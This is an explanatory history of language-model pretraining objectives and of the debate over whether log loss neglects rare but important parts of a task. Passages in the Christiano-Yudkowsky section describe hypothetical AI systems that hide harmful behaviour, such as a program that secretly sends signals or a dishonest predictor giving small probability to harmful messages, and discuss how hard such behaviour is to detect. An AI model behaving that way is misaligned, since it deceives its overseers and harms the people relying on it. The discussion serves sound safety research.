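All four models used log loss. ELECTRA's main model applied it to a yes-or-no question, and the others applied it to a choice among the whole vocabulary. The contest was therefore about what a model should predict and from what context. Hardly anyone involved questioned log loss itself.

### How next-sentence prediction lost its support

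To find out which part of BERT's training mattered, Devlin and colleagues trained versions of the smaller BERT model on the same data with parts of the objective removed:

| Pretraining | Inference (MNLI) | Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words and next sentence | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
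| Left to right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |

Masked-word prediction beat left-to-right prediction on every test, but some of the gap comes from the context available to the finished models. During fine-tuning, the left-to-right model still couldn't use the words to the right of the current one, which made it much harder to mark where an answer begins and ends. When Devlin and colleagues added an LSTM that read in both directions, the left-to-right model's reading-comprehension score rose from 77.8 to 84.9, although its paraphrase score fell further. The experiment shows that masking combined with two-sided context was better than left-to-right prediction, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

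The table also seemed to show that next-sentence prediction was useful, since removing it lowered the QNLI score by 3.5 points. A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), at Facebook and the University of Washington, contradicted this finding in *RoBERTa*. They retrained the smaller BERT model with several input formats, keeping the number of steps and the batch size fixed, and reported the median of five runs. The model scored 84.0 on MNLI and 64.2 on RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school examinations, when trained on paired segments with next-sentence prediction. It scored 84.7 and 65.6 when trained on continuous text from one document without next-sentence prediction.

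The Facebook group suggests that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the next-sentence loss but kept feeding the model pairs of segments. Half of those pairs would have been unrelated passages, so the model would have had less continuous text to learn from, with no benefit in return. The group's own MNLI score fell to 82.9 when it used pairs of single sentences instead of longer segments, which supports the idea that long stretches of text matter. If the group is right, Devlin and colleagues attributed harm caused by the input format to the missing objective.

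BERT's accuracy on next-sentence prediction had been another hint that the task was weak. Devlin and colleagues mention that the finished model was right 97 to 98% of the time. A random passage from another document is usually easy to recognize by its different subject, and a model that makes so few errors can learn little more from the task.

Unequal amounts of training also distorted the comparison between BERT and XLNet, a 2019 model that predicts tokens in varied orders. XLNet had overtaken BERT, which made its objective look superior. Liu and colleagues then kept BERT's masked-word prediction, dropped next-sentence prediction, and trained for longer with larger batches and about ten times as much text. Their model, RoBERTa, scored 88.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with 88.4 for XLNet. Raffel and colleagues estimated that BERT had trained on about 137 billion tokens and RoBERTa on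 2.2 trillion. Most of the apparent advantage of XLNet's objective could have come from more training, though Liu and colleagues conceded that XLNet might also improve with more tuning.

Carefully retraining BERT, even without extra data, raised its SQuAD score more than the disputed next-sentence prediction objective did. The Facebook group's version, which kept that objective, scored 90.4, compared with 88.5 for the published model. This gain of 1.9 points is about three times the 0.6 points that the objective had appeared to contribute.

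### T5's controlled comparison

Raffel and colleagues set out to compare objectives while holding everything else fixed. They turned every task into text, so a model reads "translate English to German: That is good." and must write "Das ist gut." This let them use the same log loss for pretraining and every downstream task. Their standard network had about 220 million parameters, divided between an encoder, which reads the input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output from left to right. They pretrained it on about 34 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on each task or group of tasks.

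For language modelling, they cut each passage at a random point, gave the first part to the encoder and had the decoder predict the rest. They also tested a decoder-only network like GPT, which had half as many parameters but needed about the same computation:

| Network | Pretraining | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English–German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | Filling gaps | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 26.98 |
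| Encoder–decoder | Language modelling | 79.56 | 64.29 | 76.02 | 26.27 |
| Encoder–decoder | None | 66.22 | 53.04 | 50.31 | 25.86 |
| Decoder only | Filling gaps | 74.70 | 55.02 | 61.14 | 25.09 |
| Decoder only | Language modelling | 73.78 | 56.51 | 53.81 | 25.23 |

The encoder–decoder scored higher on every task when it was pretrained to fill gaps than when it was pretrained on language modelling. The differences were 3.7 points on GLUE and 7.1 on SuperGLUE, a harder set of similar tests. Chance cannot explain them, because ten runs of the standard model had standard deviations of only 0.24 and 0.42 on these tests. This is better evidence about the objective than BERT's ablation, because the encoder could use context on both sides of a word under either objective. The decoder-only network did better with language modelling on SuperGLUE and German translation, so Raffel and colleagues slightly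 overstate the result when they write that filling gaps always does better.

Most of the benefit came from pretraining on any sensible objective. Language modelling raised the encoder–decoder's GLUE score by 13.3 points over no pretraining, and filling gaps instead raised it by a further 3.7. A poor objective could give much less benefit. A network trained to restore the order of shuffled words in each passage scored only 73.17 on GLUE.

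How words were hidden mattered much less. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave nearly the same results, and only 50% was clearly worse. Hiding runs of about three tokens worked slightly better than choosing each token independently. Raffel and colleagues concluded that the choice among these variants should depend on how much computation each required, and that searching further among similar objectives might not bring significant gains.

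The choice of training text had effects of a similar size. Pretraining on Wikipedia and books instead of general web pages raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.36 to 73.24, a larger gain than any variation in the masking produced. Almost all of it came from MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction, where the share of questions answered exactly right rose from about 26% to 51%. Matching the pretraining text to the task is useful when the task is known in advance, but Raffel and colleagues found it unsatisfying as a guide to training a model for tasks of every kind.

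They also warned that changing one thing at a time could miss interactions. An objective that performed worse than another on their standard network might perform better on a larger one, and testing every combination would have cost far too much. The comparison also didn't cover models used without fine-tuning, which is how people were soon using the largest models.

### Prompting changes the test

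OpenAI kept next-token prediction for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but changed how people used the model. Instead of fine-tuning it, users wrote a prompt, which is text whose natural continuation is the answer. To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers gave it a document followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often comes before a summary. With GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, they often included a few worked examples in the prompt.

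Fine-tuning BERT requires labelled examples and produces a separate model for each task, while one prompted model can attempt any task a user can describe. Prompting also tests whether a model can do things it wasn't trained to do. By 2022, most record-setting language models came with results from prompting only.

Prompting favoured next-token prediction because a prompted model does what it did in pretraining, which is to continue a text. BERT outputs exactly as many tokens as it reads, so it can't easily write an answer of unknown length. T5 does produce text in pretraining, but only the short missing pieces of a passage, separated by markers. Filling gaps was the better objective on the measure T5's developers had used, but it was unsuitable for prompting, and this was clear before anyone had compared scores.

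Next-token prediction also makes fuller use of the training text, because it computes a loss on every token the model reads, while T5's objective does so on fewer than one in five. This advantage had not been enough to make it the better objective when models were judged after fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues found that masked-word prediction converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right prediction but became more accurate almost immediately.

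### The same models under two tests

Each of the two objectives had now beaten the other on a different test, with models of very different sizes. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on the same models. The study was part of BigScience, an open research collaboration, and used about 830,000 hours on Google's AI chips.

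They trained six models, pairing each of three kinds of network with each of two objectives. The first network was a decoder-only network like GPT's, in which each token can see only earlier ones. The second was a decoder in which tokens could also see later ones within the input, but not within the output. The third was an encoder–decoder like T5's. The objectives were language modelling and filling gaps. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder–decoders 11 billion, which made the computation roughly equal.

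Every model was trained on 168 billion tokens, which equalises the computation but not the number of predictions each model learns from. With next-token prediction, the GPT-style network learned from all of the tokens. The other two networks could not be tested on text they had already seen, so they learned from about 50% under language modelling. All three learned from about 18% when filling gaps. Wang and colleagues treated these differences as part of the trade-off between objectives, which is reasonable for a team with a fixed budget.

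Straight after pretraining, the GPT-style model with next-token prediction answered prompts best. On a collection of tests from the research group EleutherAI, it averaged 44.2%, ahead of 43.5% for the decoder with two-sided input and 39.9% for the encoder–decoder. Random guessing would have scored 32.9%. On a second collection, all three models scored close to chance. The researchers left out the gap-filling models because early checks had shown they were unsuitable for direct prompting, so the results compare next-token prediction only with other forms of language modelling.

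They then fine-tuned all six models on many labelled tasks written as prompts (multitask fine-tuning) and tested them on other tasks. After this, the encoder–decoder trained to fill gaps did best on both collections. The decoder with two-sided input and the same objective was a close second on the EleutherAI tests, but the GPT-style network trained to fill gaps did much worse. The ranking of objectives therefore depends on the network, and filling gaps beats predicting the next token only in networks that can use context from both sides.

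The choice of tests also affected the results. GPT-style models did much better on tasks that appeared only in the EleutherAI collection. Much of that difference came from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, which is itself next-word prediction. Many of the collection's prompts also came from OpenAI, whose researchers had tuned them by hand to maximize GPT-3's performance.

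The reversal took only 13 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than 8% of the number used in pretraining. A team choosing an objective before training would have needed to know the model's size and data, and also whether it would later fine-tune the model on many tasks, a practice that had only just appeared.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model could switch objectives after pretraining, which made the first choice less binding. They took a GPT-style model trained on next-token prediction, allowed it to see both sides of its input, and continued pretraining it to fill gaps. It reached a given loss 3.3 times as fast as a model trained from scratch. After 51 billion tokens of this and then multitask fine-tuning, it beat a model that had instead been trained on another 51 billion tokens of next-token prediction, and it had the best score in the study on the EleutherAI tests. A team could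 therefore have one model for writing text and another for multitask fine-tuning with about 1.3 times the compute needed to train one. Switching in the other direction also worked, but was only 1.6 times as fast as starting over.

UL2, which Google researchers published in 2022, mixed several objectives during pretraining instead of choosing one. Some examples have short gaps, like T5's. Others have long gaps, or so many gaps that most of the text is missing. In the rest, the model sees the beginning of a passage and has to write what follows. In the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", it might have to supply "for inviting" or everything after "Thank you". A marker at the start of each example indicates its type, and users can later add the marker that suits their task. UL2's developers reported that the mixture outperformed both T5-style and GPT-style training across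 a range of fine-tuned and prompted tasks.

Next-token prediction nonetheless became the usual choice for models that write text. Masked-word prediction remained in use mainly in encoders, which people use to classify documents or search them by meaning. Even there, large models trained on next-token prediction and then converted into encoders began to outperform the older kind. The converted models were also larger and had seen more text, so their advantage may not have come from the training objective, a problem RoBERTa had already exposed in earlier comparisons in 2019.

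*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the objective from the effects of size and data by training 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters under controlled conditions. Masked-word prediction generally gave better results on tasks that depend on representing text. Models trained with next-token prediction learned more from limited data and were more stable to fine-tune. For a fixed amount of computation, the best results came from starting with next-token prediction and finishing with masked words, the order that had also worked best in the 2022 experiments on switching.

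## 2015 to 2023: the argument that log loss neglects rare but important parts of a task

While most language researchers were arguing over what a model should predict, a few people concerned with AI safety questioned log loss itself. They worried that a model trained to predict well on average would handle everything common and fail at something rare on which the whole task depended. Others made narrower versions of the complaint. Collobert, Weston and colleagues wrote in 2011 that log loss neglects rare but legal phrases, and OpenAI researchers later objected that likelihood treats an invented fact in a summary and an odd choice of synonym as the same kind of error. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

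1. Log loss is an average over tokens, so each part of a task counts in proportion to how often it comes up in the training text.
2. How often something comes up is a poor guide to how much it matters.
3. A real model lacks the capacity, data or training to get everything right.
4. Therefore, a model trained by log loss will learn common things first and best, and may never learn some rare things that matter a great deal.

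Critics and defenders of log loss disagree about how far real models fall short of perfect prediction, and about whether learning the common parts of a task eventually forces a model to learn the rare parts too. Both accept that log loss is an average and that a rare token can matter more than a common one.

### One token in ten thousand

Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a text is of any use, such as the "not" in a legal opinion, and a model gives the correct word there a probability of 0.5. If it learns to give 0.99, the loss on that token falls from 1 bit to about 0.015 bits. Averaged over the 10,000 tokens, the reduction is about 0.0001 bits per token. Now suppose the model could instead learn a minor pattern in punctuation that lowers the loss by 0.001 bits on every token. This would reduce the average loss about ten times as much, so if the model has room for only one of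 the two improvements, training will favour punctuation. An engineer who knew which tokens were decisive could multiply their loss by 11, which would be just enough to make training favour them instead.

The result is different when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives the decisive word a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is about 20 bits, and learning the right answer lowers the average by 0.002 bits, twice the reduction from the punctuation. The two reductions are equal when the probability is about one in a thousand. Log loss therefore strongly penalizes a model that gives the decisive word almost no probability, but has a much weaker effect on one that splits its probability between that word and its opposite.

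No single token can add more than a fixed amount to the Brier score, and the score is almost the same whether a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. Log loss is about 10 bits higher in the second case. Someone who worries about rare events therefore has a reason to prefer log loss to the Brier score.

This protection covers only things that occur in the training text. Log loss heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something that occurs, but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to something that doesn't. If a model assigns a millionth of its probability to a disastrous output that never appears in the text, its loss at that point rises by about 0.0000014 bits.

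### A robot that imitates by failing

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* argues that an imperfect imitator can be useless. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its attraction is that it would never do anything the user wouldn't do, so it would not plot to seize power unless the user would. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, because if the user is bad at a task, another AI can help and the copycat can imitate the two of them together. His main objection is that no realistic machine will be able to copy a person exactly in any rich setting.

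In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack blocks only by going slowly, which takes ten seconds, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano claims that the best imitation is for the robot to fail every time, on many natural definitions, including the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, the KL divergence between their behaviours, and the difficulty of telling them apart. But the user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

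The claim about matching behaviour is easy to confirm. A robot that always fails matches the person 5% of the time, while one that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails otherwise matches the person on only 0.25% of trials. The claim about KL divergence depends on the direction, which Christiano doesn't specify. In the forward direction, which is the one minimised by training on log loss, the divergence is infinite for every robot, because none can do the fast stacking that the person usually does. In the reverse direction, the divergence is 4.3 bits for a robot that always fails and infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly.

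To get finite numbers in both directions, suppose the person is slow once in a thousand trials and the robot is fast once in a thousand:

| | Stacks fast | Stacks slowly | Fails | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot that usually stacks | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.050 | 9.38 bits | 9.38 bits |
| Robot that nearly always fails | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 9.17 bits | 4.30 bits |

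Christiano is right about both directions of the divergence, although the forward divergence is only 0.2 bits lower for the failing robot. Nearly all of the forward loss comes from fast stacking, which neither robot can do.

Unlike the robot, a language model can output any token, but it may not know which one is correct. Suppose an expert answers a type of question correctly 95% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know", and a model imitating the expert can only narrow the answer to 1,000 equally plausible numbers. The model gets the lowest log loss by saying "I don't know" 5% of the time and guessing a number the other 95%, and almost every guess will be wrong. Under the reverse divergence, the best imitation is to say "I don't know" every time, which is also what a user would want. The two directions of the divergence therefore give different results here, and minimizing log loss makes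 the model attempt too much, whereas the robot attempted too little. In both cases, a limited imitator should do something its teacher rarely or never does, and minimizing a measure of its distance from the teacher can't be relied on to produce that behavior.

The example matters beyond robots because much training is imitation. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) observes that translation systems copy human translators and speech recognisers copy human transcribers, though researchers don't usually think of it that way. Language models also learn by imitation in pretraining, where they copy everyone who wrote the text.

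One objection is that a good predictor with enough examples will learn every human skill it is able to learn, so problems arise only from scarce data or poor training. This objection doesn't apply to the robot, whose arm is slow however much data it has. Christiano later explained that he had mainly been thinking of an AI that imitates a team of a person and many AI helpers. The team is more capable than the imitator by design, so the imitator is bound to lack the capacity to copy it fully.

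As a remedy, he suggested having the AI maximise either how good the outcome is or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He called this sensible but was wary of it because maximisation has its own dangers, and he still thought it worth trying to repair imitation.

### When a few errors are too many

A single output can also do so much harm that a model's average performance hardly matters. In February 2018, Christiano argued that a powerful system must never fail too badly, even with small probability or on inputs unlike its training data, and that good average performance on the training data doesn't ensure this. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, restates the problem with the example of an AI assistant that may be safe in general, but would be catastrophic if it ever recommended an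 action that led to needless harm on a large scale. Developers search for inputs that cause such failures, but there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

This objection applies to every objective that averages over examples, so replacing log loss with the Brier score would not answer it. Giving dangerous cases more weight helps only if engineers can find them and put them in the training data. Christiano proposed training a second AI to look for inputs on which the first one fails, proving mathematically that certain failures can't happen, and inspecting the model's internal workings. He regarded all three as difficult.

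A critic of Christiano's proposals added that the importance of an output often depends on the other outputs. A wrong character ruins an otherwise correct program, but does no further harm to one that already has a syntax error. So a fixed weight for each token can't represent what the programmer wants. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, any error breaks it, and the model gets each token right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The program works 37% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.9999 makes it work 90% of the time, but lowers the log loss by only 0.0013 bits per token.

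In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, pressed Christiano on how quickly a person's good properties disappear as imitation becomes less exact. Yudkowsky found imitation exciting because an exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the original, which isn't true of an AI trained to win that person's approval. As an example, he imagined asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to test that the program solves them, but very hard to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid this problem.

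Yudkowsky thought the safety of an inexact imitation depended on the kind of error. An imitation that acted just like Christiano but was slightly less clever would be fairly safe. If closeness was measured by the numerical distance between outputs, he expected the safety guarantee to vanish quickly. If the imitation only had to be good enough that people couldn't tell it from a person, nothing would protect against harms that people can't detect. Log loss is one measure of closeness, and a model with low log loss can make any of these kinds of error.

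Yudkowsky also estimated how much evidence it would take to detect a dishonest predictor. If the predictor moves a millionth of its probability to harmful messages and is otherwise as good as an honest one, a million samples of real human behaviour favour the honest predictor by a factor of less than three. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million samples, and in the scheme under discussion, each sample was a day of somebody's work. The earlier calculation showed the same weakness, which is that log loss barely penalises a small probability given to something that never happens.

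Yudkowsky summed up his objections by saying that the approach could not work without an aligned superintelligence to begin with. In his replies, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to examine each AI's reasoning, so that an imperfect imitation could make mistakes everywhere without pursuing a harmful goal. His best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a few samples to expose each bad predictor.

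The two men did not settle the question, which is still disputed. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including some by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and conclude that the arguments are mistaken. Even if correct, this conclusion covers only extinction, and a model can neglect a rare but important part of a task in much more ordinary ways.

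### People and models at the same guessing game

If log loss mostly reflects what people care about, then a model that predicts text better than people should also write better. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested whether models predict text better by giving people and models the same prediction task. They noted that earlier claims of human superiority rested on weak evidence. One widely repeated figure, a human perplexity of 12, came from fitting a curve to the scores of weak models and extrapolating far beyond the data.

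In their first game, 60 people read random passages of web text and guessed each token in turn, seeing the right answer after every guess. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory, Redwood Research, and members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

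Some of this gap arises because people don't know how a model divides words into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change was due to how words were divided, because the filter also removed many rare names, for example, and models know far more of those than any one person does.

Log loss measures the probability given to the correct token, not whether that token was judged most likely, so the second game estimated people's probabilities. People can't state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the game asked them to compare two at a time. Suppose a player thinks the correct token is twice as likely as a second candidate and four times as likely as a third, and there are no others. The player's probability for the correct token is then 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 0.57. The researchers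 showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Using a model to generate the alternatives focused the questions on plausible tokens, and the formula corrected for how often the model produces each one. The players' estimated perplexity was higher than that of the language models tested in the same way.

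This estimate is much less reliable than the accuracy figures. It rests on 120 passages and 1,640 comparisons, and on the assumption that all players have the same probabilities. Players could choose from only 11 values between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at stating probabilities would score badly even if they predicted language well. The method also tends to underestimate perplexity, by up to half a bit of loss in the researchers' checks, but the gap between people and models was much larger.

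After peer review, one of the researchers wrote that the first version had slightly overstated the results, and that it was no longer clear that GPT-2 small beat people. He remained confident that even the smallest models used to write text beat people easily. The human players were also beginners. Go programs were called "superhuman" after they beat professionals who had trained for years, and nobody has trained that way at guessing tokens.

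GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people do, but models of about its size predicted web text at least as well as the human players. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor must spread its probabilities over all the plausible ones. That requires knowing many details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. This result supports the critics of log loss, because coherence matters a great deal to readers, and a model that lacks it can evidently still predict well by knowing many names, formats and turns of phrase.

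Two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Rohin Shah, then argued over what the result meant. Barnett thought it misleading to call these models superhuman at language modelling. In his view, the real task is to write whole texts as people do, and models failed at it by writing long passages that no person would. He compared the result to a tennis robot that predicts an expert's next muscle movement better than any person can, but plays badly. He argued that next-token prediction hides this failure because most tokens are easy to predict without following the whole text. He proposed having judges try to tell human articles from generated ones.

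Shah replied that the log loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a model that predicts tokens better also predicts texts better. He said Barnett was talking about writing, which is a different task from assigning probabilities to everything on the internet. He also thought the proposed standard was unfair, because if the target is whatever people write, people are perfect at it by definition and no machine can do better.

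Shah and Barnett were each right about a different quantity. Shah was asking how much probability the model gives to texts that people wrote, which is the forward direction of the divergence. Barnett was asking how probable the model's own texts would be as human writing, which is close to the reverse direction. A model that writes incoherently can score well on the first and very badly on the second. For example, the model described by Theis and colleagues produces noise 99% of the time, with little effect on its log loss. So incoherence does add to log loss, as Shah said, but it can be a very small part of the total.

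### Whether the last fractions of a bit require reasoning

Defenders of log loss agree that the important part of a task is small, but they conclude that log loss does not neglect it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes what a model learns as its loss falls during training. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

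From then on, the gains become tiny while what the model still has to learn becomes harder, which Branwen sums up as "the last bits are deepest". He gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses 1 bit on that choice, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. A model that describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still gets wrong, including cause and effect, common sense and the motives of people in a story. A model can't predict the end of a detective story well without working out who did it.

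He compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone picks up a mug or walks downstairs equally well, but people differ in rare choices, where one mistake among millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in the average can therefore be worth a great deal if it comes from those choices. Critics of log loss would agree, but would add that if the valuable part of the loss is so small, training may not reduce it.

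Branwen replies that a model runs out of easier things to learn. Once its probabilities after a common phrase match the true frequencies, the effects of further examples of that phrase cancel out, and training changes the model only where it is still wrong. Limited capacity can even help. A model can memorise a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add, but a huge body of text contains too many sums to memorise, and a general method then takes up less room than the list. That method also works on sums too rare to have appeared in the text. Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, which could do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although its training gave none of these any special weight.

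He admits that the argument didn't convince him before GPT-3, because it shows only that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, not that any real model would reach that loss. Training might have needed more text than exists, or models might have kept learning surface facts without learning to reason. He thinks GPT-3's results answered these doubts. They do show that log loss can teach some rare and difficult skills, but they don't show which others the model failed to learn.

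Branwen says, plausibly, that if a model predicted every string as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that it understood them. Human-level log loss is a much weaker sign of understanding, because log loss is an average. A model can match a person's average by predicting names and formats much better and plots and arguments much worse, as small models seem to have done in the prediction games.

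### How hard prediction can get

In 2023, Yudkowsky defended a related claim, that GPT models are predictors and not imitators. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human writing could never become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model predicting the list is given the product first and must factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, a model has to predict the result of an experiment from the description of the method, whereas the scientist wrote the result down after seeing it.

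Much human writing also takes hours to draft, but the model must predict each word of it in a fixed number of steps. Predicting which error a particular person will make is harder than making the error, because it requires knowing that person well. Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPT models are trained on is harder than being a human, so training on human text does not limit them to human intelligence.

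Christiano agreed that log loss has no such ceiling but doubted that we can infer much about real models from this. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is harder than most unsolved problems that people work on. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive. We therefore learn little about a player who is nowhere near perfect from the difficulty of perfect play. Another critic made the same point by arguing that a system with limited resources would not use them on predictions that take a lot of resources to improve.

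These replies greatly weaken Yudkowsky's argument as a defence of log loss, though he did not mainly intend it as one. He shows that log loss rewards even the rarest and most difficult abilities. This is compatible with the argument from rare but important tokens, which is that the reward may be too small for an imperfect model to learn those abilities. The text also limits what there is to predict. After the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a model gets the lowest loss by predicting what people write there, and nobody has yet written down a cure.

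### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea that models learn common things first into a mathematical model. They were trying to explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, although particular abilities often appear suddenly. They suppose that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given one or has not. Networks learn the skills that reduce the loss most before the others. Finally, how often each skill is needed follows a power law. If the skills are numbered from most to least used, a random token needs skill number k with a probability proportional to

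1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.4, the value in one of their experiments, the hundredth skill comes up about 1/630 as often as the first.

In the simplest version, each token needs one skill, and the loss on it is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of approximately

a + constant × (b − a)/n^α

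If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, and the part of the loss above the floor a falls as a power of the network's size. If data is the limit instead, and a network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it, then learning ten times as many skills takes 10^(α+1) times as much data, or about 25 times as much with α at 0.4.

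Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 small tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros held an odd or even number of ones. A code at the start of the string identified the task. As the networks got larger or trained on more examples, they learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Since the data were built to fit the theory, this shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

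They then measured the loss of the Pythia language models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding the table of word vectors), on about 10 million tokens. For all but the largest model, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of about 0.083, so a model with ten times as many parameters had about 17% lower loss. If the theory holds for language, that reduction corresponds to learning ten times as many skills. Branwen made a similar claim, that small reductions in loss late in training reflect a great deal of learning.

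The losses on individual tokens fit the simple theory less well. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as if the model had acquired a single missing skill. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them requires many skills. Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens automatically into apparent skills and found that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the expected power law, though they call this result tentative.

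They also found that losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the average, most of which came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. Nearly all the remaining loss is therefore on tokens that the models predict badly, so the critics' description of a model that keeps improving on easy cases is too simple. But a token can be hard to predict without being important. An unfamiliar surname or a random serial number also has a high loss, and no amount of training will make it predictable.

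Both sides can use the theory. Defenders of log loss can argue that no useful skill is left out for good, because a larger model gets further down the list. Critics can argue that every finite model stops somewhere on the list, and that the order doesn't depend on which skills people need. It depends on how often a skill is used and how much it reduces loss each time. A skill used on one token in 10,000 that reduces loss by 20 bits comes before a skill used on one in 1,000 that reduces it by 1 bit, regardless of their value to the user.

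The theory also gives a rough idea of what reweighting could achieve. With the exponent measured for Pythia, multiplying the loss on a rare skill by 11 moves it about nine times closer to the front of the list, so a model about a ninth of the size would learn it. The benefit for that skill disappears once models are large enough to learn it without extra weight. Defenders can therefore say that larger models will resolve each particular complaint, but critics can always point to rarer skills that those models have not learned. The theory treats skills as independent, so it probably overstates the benefit of reweighting, since a model can't learn a rare skill such as checking a proof before it has learned the common ones it depends on.

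The two sides therefore expect different results from experiments that change token weights. If the critics are right, extra weight on tokens known to matter should markedly improve a model of fixed size on tasks that depend on them, with little harm to its average loss. Models with the same log loss should also differ considerably in rare abilities, depending on which tokens their training emphasized. If the defenders are right, average loss should predict most abilities well, including rare ones, and extra weight on any given skill should help less as models grow. Both sides can expect gains in small models, so such gains would not settle the dispute. Even a large and lasting gain would not resolve Christiano's worry about catastrophic errors, because a reweighted loss is still an average.

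## 2015 to 2025: training on quality scores and human judgement

Engineers have to know which tokens matter before they can give them extra weight. They don't need to know this if they score a whole translation or summary at once and train the model to write outputs that score well. From 2015, researchers tried this with neural networks, first with the automatic scores their field already used to judge systems, and later with scores learned from human judgements.

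### Training on the test score

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) criticized log loss on two grounds. First, it trains a model to continue text that people wrote, but a model in use has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Second, researchers judged translations by BLEU and summaries by a similar measure, ROUGE, so they were training models on one quantity and testing them on another. Och's minimum error rate training had dealt with the second problem, but only for a handful of weights.

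BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation by a person. It counts what share of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the patient must not take this medicine at night":

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
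|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient must take this medicine at night | 8 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 61 |
| the patient should not take this drug at night | 7 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

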